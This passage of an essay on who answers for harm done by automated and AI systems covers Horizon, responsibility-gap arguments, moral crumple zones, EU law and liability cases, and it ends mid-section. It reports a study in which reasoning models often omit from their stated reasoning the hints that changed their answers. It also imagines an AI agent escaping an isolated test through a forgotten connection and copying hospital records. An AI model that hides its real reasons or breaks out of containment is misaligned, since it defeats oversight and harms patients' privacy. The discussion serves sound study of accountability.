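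Horizon's errors were not easy to notice, and the legal presumption that computers work correctly made subpostmasters responsible for finding them. They needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu kept the log of known errors and the Post Office decided what to disclose. A defendant who could only deny taking the money had no evidence to counter Horizon's records.

The rule has a practical defence. Almost every trial now uses records from phones, cameras or bank systems, and proving that each device worked would take a lot of court time for little benefit. The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters either, because it let a witness who was not a computer expert vouch for a machine, and the Post Office could easily have found someone to vouch for Horizon.

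Critics have proposed a compromise between the two rules: if a defendant seriously disputes a computer record, the party relying on it would have to hand over its error logs, audits and record of changes to the system. This seems fairer than either rule because it puts the burden on the people who can check the system. The present presumption discourages them from checking. As long as the court assumes that the system works, a company gains nothing in court by testing it, and could lose the case if a test finds a fault. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the rule.

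## Whether anyone is to blame when a machine decides

Programmers wrote Horizon's rules, so the later disputes were about which people were to blame. Many newer systems learn their behavior from data instead, and some philosophers argue that when such a system does harm, there may be nobody to blame.

A machine cannot be punished the way a human expert can. A regulator can take away a negligent doctor's licence and a court can fine her, but when a company withdraws a faulty model, it is only replacing a product.

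The doctor can also explain her diagnosis. She may be wrong about her reasons, or lie about them, but colleagues can question her, and she risks her career if they catch her lying. A chatbot's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a caseworker who asks a chatbot why it flagged a claim can't assume that the reply gives the real reason.

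### Barriers older than machine learning

Holding anyone to account for computer errors was hard long before chatbots. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability.

One obstacle to assigning blame is that many people may have contributed to the harm, which is known as the problem of many hands. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she did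 not notice when the machine was set to give an overdose. Many people could have acted differently, but the engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one of them.

Another barrier to assigning blame is the way people talk about bugs. A programmer who knows that her program must contain mistakes has a reason to test it and to limit the damage they can do. But because every large program has bugs, people can easily treat them as nobody's fault.

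The other two barriers are using the computer as a scapegoat, as when a clerk tells a customer that the computer made a mistake, and what Nissenbaum calls ownership without liability. Software companies claim full ownership of their programs, but their licences disclaim responsibility for any damage the programs cause.

All four barriers can protect people who are to blame, but they do not establish the much stronger claim that sometimes nobody is to blame.

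### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made that stronger claim about machines that learn. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. We can justly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, we can usually find that person. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. If a candle burns down a house, we blame the person who lit it. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.
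3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while people are using it, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of what it does.
5. Society is unlikely to give up such machines, so it has to find some way of dealing with this gap.

Most of the paper defends the third step. A programmer who writes instructions line by line can inspect and correct them. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so people can only find out what it does by testing it. A system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to find out what works.

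One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learn to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the shortest possible, but it could not have predicted this wait.

The argument applies to fewer machines than it may seem to. Many models, including the scoring model at the benefits office, stop learning before anyone uses them. That model always gives the same wage records the same score, so the analyst could have tested it on people paid every four weeks and seen the result, though he might not have been able to explain it.

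### Sparrow's weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him with a war crime.

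Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience and makes its own choices, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commanding officer.** She sent the weapon into battle, but if it really chose its own target, she did not control the choice.
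- **The machine.** To punish it, we would have to make it suffer, in a way that would leave us feeling we had wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent.

A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because in a just war somebody must be able to answer for each death. The dead soldiers' families are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened.

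Sparrow admits that unpredictability alone does not create this problem. A commander who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and she remains responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks the weapons that existed when he wrote were still like artillery in this respect. This is a problem for Matthias's example of the lifts, which are unpredictable but lack the richer autonomy Sparrow has in mind, with goals and reasons of their own.

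Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot fully understand what they are doing. He thinks it is hard to hold either the children or their commanders responsible for what the children do. But most people would surely blame a commander more for giving a rifle to someone who could not be responsible for using it.

The problem can arise even when a person makes the final decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire and relies on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. If the computer is wrong, it is hard to blame the pilot for trusting it. The caseworker has more time, but she also depends on a judgment that she did not make and can't easily check.

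### Blame for the decision to use the machine

Most critics of these arguments look at a decision made before the machine acted. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders do have control over what autonomous weapons do. If a commander does not send the weapon, it kills nobody, so the harm depends on her order, even if the order never mentioned that harm. This is close to counterfactual responsibility, which would hold her responsible for the same reason.

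Himmelreich deliberately leaves aside what the commander knew, and control of this kind is very easy to have. A man who opens a factory controls, in this sense, whether anyone dies in a car crash on the way to work there, but we do not blame him for the crashes. Blame therefore depends heavily on what a person knew, or should have known, about the risks of using the machine.

When someone uses a machine on thousands of people, knowing its average performance seems to be enough to foresee that it will wrong some of them. Matthias thought this knowledge was no help, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, a given lift could still make a mistake. But suppose a manager knows that a model wrongly stops 1% of payments, and he uses it on 10,000 claims. He can't tell who will lose their money, but he can't say he didn't know that some people would, because he can expect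 about 100 to lose it and the chance that nobody will is practically zero.

Knowing this does not automatically make the manager blameworthy. A health service that vaccinates millions of people knows that a few will react badly, and it may still be right to go ahead. But it has to show that the benefits are worth the harm and that there is no safer way to get them. The manager could not show this, because he could have kept paying people while somebody reviewed their claims.

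Peter Königs accepts that there may be responsibility gaps but thinks we need not worry much about them. The most obvious worry is that people will have no reason to prevent harm if nobody can be blamed for it. Königs replies that a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. If an engineer was negligent, she is to blame, however autonomous the machine was, so people would still have a reason to be careful. Champagne quotes and criticises his argument in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*.

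Champagne argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. Someone who called an event a calamity but said it was nothing to worry about would not have understood the word. The argument is weaker than it appears, because we may mistakenly feel that somebody must be to blame for an accident when nobody is.

His other objection is that precautions are useless against a truly autonomous robot, because its decisions have no link to anything its makers did. He imagines a gun loaded with tiny cartoon cowboys, any of whom might fly off in whatever direction he chose. But he says that only autonomy in this strict sense, something like free will, creates a gap in responsibility, and that nobody has yet built a robot with it. If he is right, this objection does not excuse today's manufacturers.

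Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous machines with bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. People accept this as long as engineers have taken all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would allow autonomous machines on similar terms, if using them reduces both the overall risk and the risk to each person, and if failures are as rare as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this assumes we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. The objection is fair for new systems, because engineers have had centuries of bridge collapses to learn from and new systems have no such record.

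Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. According to Bleher and Braun, who build on his work, he argues that we often hold people responsible in complicated situations, as when we hold pet owners responsible for damage they could neither foresee nor directly control. However, the pet example is better evidence for liability than for blame. If a gentle old dog suddenly bites a visitor, its owner should pay for the stitches, but few people would think she had behaved badly.

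We also don't need to pick just one person. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that we can work out who is responsible for a weapon by looking at the whole military chain of command. In the benefits office, this would mean asking what the minister and the manager each decided before the caseworker saw a score.

On balance, the critics have the stronger argument about blame. A true gap in responsibility is possible only if the people who built and chose the machine took every precaution we could reasonably expect, including not using it if the risk was too high. Such gaps will be less common than harm caused by machines.

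### Four kinds of gap

Even if somebody is to blame, other kinds of responsibility may be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
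| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is part of their job, and are able and willing to do it | A manager who considers only the technical benefits of a product |

The benefits office probably doesn't have the culpability gap that Matthias and Sparrow wrote about, since the manager is at fault, but it has the other three. The caseworker can't tell the cleaner why she scored 86. The department bought its model from an outside firm, which might refuse to disclose how the model works. And nobody thought it was their job to ask whether a score should stop a payment.

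The gap in public accountability arises partly because different people now make the choices. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that welfare offices used to leave much to the judgment of caseworkers, whom claimants could meet and argue with. Automated systems move much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems some American states used to allocate benefits.

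All four gaps can occur without a system that learns, as in a complicated bureaucracy with simple software. Closing one gap may leave the others open. For example, if the analyst's firm added a clear explanation to every score, the caseworker could answer the cleaner's question, but it would still be nobody's job to act on the answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that better technology or new liability laws alone would be enough, and favour designing the whole arrangement for what they call meaningful human control.

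### When people want someone to punish

People may want to punish somebody even when nobody deserves it. In *Robots, Law, and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that this will become more common as robots do more harm. Victims will want retribution, but the robot can't be a fitting target for it, and the people behind the robot may not have done anything to deserve it. He thought people might then punish scapegoats, or lose faith in the law because it failed to punish anyone. He added that this gap might help those who want criminal justice to be less about retribution.

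This prediction is about how people will feel, so it could be correct even if the critics are right that true gaps are rare. A family that has lost someone may hear only that an investigation found no individual at fault.

In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some gaps are worth having. Some decisions are tragic, in that every option wrongs or fails somebody. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for the rest of her life, although she did nothing wrong. Danaher thinks that letting a machine make such choices could spare people some of this burden.

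Letting a machine decide spares the doctor at the bedside a tragic choice, but somebody still has to choose what the machine will consider, such as whether a patient's age matters. That choice is just as tragic, though easier to make because it isn't about anyone in particular. Sparing the doctor seems reasonable as long as the people who set the priorities do so openly. If they later say that the computer decided, they are using it to hide their own responsibility, which is called agency laundering.

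The office had a better option in the cleaner's case, so that case was not tragic either. Making the caseworker feel less guilty would only have made people less likely to look for that option.

### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Maximilian Kiener proposed in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) that a person can take on responsibility she did not have before, much as she can take on a duty by making a promise. She becomes answerable rather than guilty, which means that the people who were harmed can expect her to respond to them. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had similarly suggested that a senior person could agree in advance to accept blame for whatever a robot does.

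Nyholm and Lang apply the idea to medicine. They argue that using opaque medical AI is permissible if the people involved voluntarily accept some responsibility for harm they are not strictly to blame for.

People may not volunteer to take responsibility, since each company or hospital involved may hope that another will, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Accepting responsibility can also have few consequences for the person who does it, as President Kennedy found. An executive can accept full responsibility and still keep her job, her bonus and the faulty system.

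In the more recent *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. This argument does not depend on volunteers. His example, from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be appalling for him to shrug and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and some assurance that he was taking care.

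If the lorry drives itself, Kiener argues, many people are in the driver's position. Engineers wrote the software, testers looked for rare failures, regulators checked that it met the standards, and somebody was using the vehicle. He concludes that there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and that the difficulty is knowing how to deal with it.

Being answerable is much weaker than being to blame, because someone who is answerable can escape blame by showing that she took proper care. Kiener has therefore not shown that somebody is always to blame. But answerability may be closer to what victims need first. The cleaner wants an explanation, an apology and her arrears, and the department could give her all three before working out whose fault it was.

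### Too many candidates instead of none

In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) also think the usual difficulty is having too many people to hold responsible. They use "diffusion" to mean that several people or organisations could be responsible and it is uncertain which of them are. This differs from the usual meaning, but such uncertainty can easily make each person feel less responsible.

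Their example is a "digital tumour board". At many hospitals, a group of specialists meets to decide how to treat each cancer patient. The digital version is a neural network trained on such groups' past decisions about breast cancer. It scores each possible treatment, such as surgery or radiation, and lists similar earlier cases. The doctors still make the decision.

If a patient gets the wrong treatment, those who might be to blame include the doctor treating her, the head of the department, the hospital and the company that built the automated system. Bleher and Braun even include the people whose data the system uses, though it is hard to see what they could have done wrong. In German hospitals, the head physician is already legally responsible for her department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient can sue the treating doctor for malpractice.

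Bleher and Braun think gaps in responsibility result from unmanaged diffusion, as when a hospital brings in the system without settling who checks its recommendations. Diffusion can also be useful, because it gives people a reason to reconsider an old, unfair division of responsibility.

The difference between a responsibility gap and diffused responsibility affects what a hospital should do. If there is a gap, an investigation will find no one to blame, and the hospital should concentrate on compensating the patient and making the system safer. If responsibility is diffused, the hospital needs an investigation, and announcing a gap too early will let off people who should have been blamed. Since the two look the same at first, it makes sense to investigate.

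### Blame that falls on the nearest person

An investigation can also blame someone too quickly. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over a failure but takes the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of the cases in her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They believed there was too much water in the system, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

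A presidential commission found that the operators made the accident worse, but it also criticised their training, their instructions and the design of the control room. The operators had the controls but lacked the information they needed to use them well. Attributing the accident to "operator error" leaves out these problems and makes the plant's design sound adequate.

A person in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. American accident investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the system never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the system was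 driving. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job. But Uber was also at fault. People are bad at watching a system for hours when it usually works, yet the company gave her that job and removed a safeguard that might have helped if she failed.

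The caseworker at the benefits office is in a similar position. Her name is on the decision to stop the cleaner's payment, and an auditor could truthfully record that a member of staff confirmed it.

### When an AI agent gets out of a test

An invented accident shows how much the choice between these views matters. A company is testing an AI agent, a program that can use a computer and carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The test machines are supposed to be isolated, but one is still connected to the internet. The agent gets into a hospital's network and copies patients' records.

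The company ran the test to find out what the agent would do, so it knew that it could not predict the agent's behaviour, and that was why the machines were supposed to be isolated. It could argue, like Matthias, that nobody told the agent to do this and nobody could have predicted it. That may be true of this hospital and these records, but a chemist who spills an unfamiliar substance can't excuse herself by saying that nobody knew whether it was poisonous. There would be a culpability gap only if the isolation had been as good as anyone could reasonably expect, which is doubtful if one forgotten connection was enough to break it.

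The engineer who forgot to close the connection is the easiest person to blame. She may deserve some blame, but blaming only her would put her in a moral crumple zone. Somebody also decided that the test could rely on a single barrier, and somebody set its deadline. An outside contractor may have built the test, and the hospital may have neglected its own security. This is diffusion as Bleher and Braun describe it, and determining who is responsible for what will take an investigation. If the company investigates, it will control most of the evidence about itself.

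The hospital does not have to wait for the result. On Kiener's view, the company is already answerable because it caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against it. The company could tell the hospital what the agent took and pay for the repairs within days. Doing so would not show that the company was to blame, and should not shield it from blame if it was.

Surprise also becomes a weaker excuse once an accident of the same kind has happened before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early experiment with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. The programmer released it on the internet, and it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were so new that it was debatable whether he had been negligent, but nobody could use that excuse today. The first company whose agent escapes from a test might have a similar defence, but if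 it told people what happened, the second company would have a much weaker one.

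## Laws and practices that make someone answerable

A company whose AI agent has escaped from a test could help others avoid the same accident by describing it, but it may prefer to keep quiet. Laws and workplace rules can require people to answer for what happened. Most apply to single decisions, such as whether the benefits office was right to stop the cleaner's payments. Fewer make anyone answer for the arrangement behind the decision, such as letting a score stop a payment before anyone reviews the claim.

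### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

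The word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid. The benefits office could say that a caseworker confirms every stop, even if she spends four seconds on each. A company that only calculates scores could say that its customers make the decisions.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her her credit score and roughly how it calculated scores. It would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded that as a trade secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

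The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise only SCHUFA would have had the explanation, and it would have had no duty to give it.

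The ruling addresses a common way for responsibility to be lost, in which an adviser and a decision-maker each say the other is responsible. The same reasoning might apply to the benefits office if caseworkers confirm nearly every score above 80, although there the scorer and the decision-maker belong to one organisation. The department could still ask for a law authorising automated stops. The CJEU said such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, put their side and challenge the decision. Passing the law would also make a legislature consider the arrangement, which Australia's parliament never did before Robodebt began.

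A right to a human decision gives little protection if the human doesn't check anything. In a hiring experiment, Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that had misjudged three of them. One group read a reminder, based on Article 22 of the GDPR, that the regulation obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

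| What the group read | Said they checked because of the GDPR (1 to 5) | Detailed pages opened, first task | Correct choices out of five, first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 2.64 | 8.3 | 4.10 |
| A warning about system errors | 2.70 | 15.2 | 4.39 |
| Their duty under the GDPR | 3.50 | 10.5 | 4.16 |

People who read about their legal duty were more likely to cite it as a reason for checking, but only the warning about errors clearly increased checking. Neither message significantly improved people's choices. The task was fairly easy, and the students may all have expected the researchers to judge them, so the law might have more effect on a tired caseworker, or it might only make her more likely to say that she checked.

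### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by regulating how companies design systems for human oversight. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

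The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026. In July 2026 it postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, mainly because technical standards were late, according to the law firm Cooley. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance. That date appears in the original act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111*, and remains in the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

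Nobody yet knows how to test whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining a clear standard as an unsolved problem, including how to tell whether overseers recognise their own automation bias. An inspector could count how often caseworkers overrule the model, but a low number might mean that they never check its output or that it is nearly always right. Planting known errors, as airports do, would be a better test.

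When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The evidence that a second person helps is mixed. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. But crew members work together, whereas the act requires separate checks, which can catch far more errors.

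The organisation that has to explain a decision may also lack the records to do so. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. If the supplier updates the model in June, a caseworker who has to explain a decision made in May might be unable to find out how the old version worked.

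### Green's objection to human oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules like these can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasize staff discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research shows people cannot do what any of these policies call for.

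People often follow an algorithm's advice when it is wrong. London police officers using live facial recognition judged matches correct three times as often as they were. When people overrule an algorithm, they often make the result worse. American judges given risk scores often detained defendants whom the scores suggested releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but it can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

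Green's other objection is that oversight rules shield the people who chose the system from blame. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that made the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and his commander. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the city's officers had not chosen to buy it. This is another moral crumple zone, but here the oversight policy creates it in advance.

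He also finds a contradiction in the Loomis case, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to see risk scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. He argues that a court has no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that when a score does change one, the judge's discretion has not removed the problem that worried the court. This argument is slightly too strong, because a score could reasonably be one consideration among several. But the court did defend Loomis's sentence on the ground that it would have been the same without the score, which gives little reason to use one.

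Green overstates how badly people perform. The pathologists and West Point cadets in more recent studies rarely gave in to wrong advice, and human agents refused many requests to cheat that language models obeyed. A human reviewer can be useful, especially if she knows the work well. But Green's point that human review gives the department cover applies even to a good reviewer. She can only correct individual outputs, and her success makes it easier for the department to avoid asking whether it should use the system at all.

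He proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm for serious decisions, it would have to publish a written case for it, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Some uses would be forbidden outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
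|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Before relying on people to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to show in experiments that they can, first with members of the public and then with its own staff. The manager at the benefits office would have had to give caseworkers some claims with known errors, including claims from people paid every four weeks, and publish how many they caught. Green models the approval stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

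His proposal addresses the arrangement itself, but there is little evidence yet that it would work. Councillors depend on experts as much as managers do, and an agency that wants a system can write a flattering report. The Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt was made up of elected politicians, who mostly read summaries. The AI Act contains a weaker version of the idea. Public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, but they do not need anyone's approval.

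### Meaningful human control

*Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, argues that an agency needs somebody with the power to suspend a system, because a reviewer may have neither the time nor the authority to challenge it. To define more exactly what real control requires, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018 for "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from debates about autonomous weapons.

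The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

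These conditions explain why a caseworker's click adds so little control. The model failed the tracking condition because it responded to a doubled wage record in the same way whether the claimant had hidden earnings or had two paydays that month, and a second click would not have changed that. A system could also meet the condition without anyone watching it, as a well-designed lift does when it will not move with its doors open.

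The benefits office probably failed the tracing condition too. The analyst understood the model but did not know that the office would use it to stop payments. The manager knew how the office used it but not that the cut-off was provisional. The office could have met the condition by requiring the manager, before he approved the rule, to learn what the analyst knew.

The tracking condition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The minister wants savings and the cleaner needs her rent, and the condition does not specify how far the model should respond to each. Green notes that even for weapons there is no agreement on what meaningful control involves. The conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a whole arrangement than as a standard for inspectors to enforce.

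### Who pays for the harm

Liability law can assign the cost of a mistake without deciding who was to blame. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the journey, and the airline refused to pay him, arguing that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

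In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal reasoned that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. That reasoning is hard to fault, though the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts.

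The case was easy because one company ran the chatbot and Moffatt had a record of its answer. Somebody harmed by a more complicated system may be unable to prove what went wrong. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes such claims easier to prove. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She must normally show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, or the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume part of her case.

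The directive would not help the cleaner, however, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as seven weeks without income. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, including some claims for financial loss and discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so people with such claims still depend mostly on national law.

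Liability can indirectly discourage deference to experts or automated systems by making it expensive, but only if enough people claim. Suppose a department wrongly stops 1,000 payments and each stop costs a claimant £400, or £400,000 in total. If one in fifty sues and wins, the department pays £8,000 in compensation. A £50,000 test that prevented every mistake would save claimants far more than it cost, but a department that cared only about compensation would have no reason to run it. Collective lawsuits narrow the gap between claimants' losses and what the department pays, as the class action over Robodebt did.

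### Putting a senior person's name on the decision

Another remedy is to decide in advance who will be answerable. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission complained that leading bankers had avoided accountability for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, requires each senior manager at a bank to have a written statement of her responsibilities. When the bank breaks the rules in her area, regulators can penalise her if they show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

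In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by an IT company in the same banking group. Many customers could not use their accounts for days or weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had failed to ensure the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. He was entitled to rely on specialists, but his job included checking whether they had good grounds for what they told him.

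The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. In the Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved how individuals behaved. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and the evaluation had no comparison group. In a 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, some banks struggled to explain what breaking the conduct rules would look like in their business. Regulators have also fined very few senior managers under the regime. This could mean either that the regime works or that cases are hard to prove.

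The formal result is that only procedures with one final decider avoid diffusion of responsibility. Naming a responsible person comes close to such a procedure without requiring that person to make every decision. The benefits office could write down that the manager is responsible for "whether and how scores are used to stop payments". This makes someone responsible for the arrangement itself, which human oversight rules generally do not do. It is fair only if the manager can also change the rule and obtain the test results; otherwise the office has only chosen in advance whom to blame.

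### Answering to an audience

Having to explain a decision can make people think harder or just get better at defending themselves. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under specific conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. Their audience must be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for reasons, and they must not know what it thinks. The audience must also judge them on how they reached the decision rather than on how it turned out.

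When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. When they learn that they must explain a decision they have already made, they look for reasons they were right. A caseworker who answers only to a manager known to like the model will probably agree with the model. If she has to justify a stop after a complaint, she will probably defend it.

Judging decisions by process rather than outcome is sensible when luck matters, since a caseworker can make every reasonable check and still be wrong, but it can lead people to follow procedures mechanically. In a forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues found in 2017 that forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for following good methods, and that the gap grew over ten months. Accountability for method did help people share knowledge that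 others could use. However, the forecasters regularly learned whether they had been right, which a benefits office rarely does unless it reviews its own decisions.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, using students in a simplified flight simulator. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Making students answer for other parts of the task did not have this effect. The caseworker is already accountable for how many claims she clears. On this evidence, an office that wants fewer mistakes has to make her accountable for accuracy and give her enough time to be accurate.

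The reminder in the hiring experiment did not work, even though the participants also knew beforehand that they would have to explain their reasoning. This may be because the researchers told them about a legal duty but did not show them where the dashboard was likely to fail.

These experiments all concern single decisions. Their findings could also apply to the manager if he had to explain his cut-off to informed critics before adopting it. That would be more valuable than making the caseworker explain each click, because the cut-off affects every claim.

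### Giving someone the job of objecting

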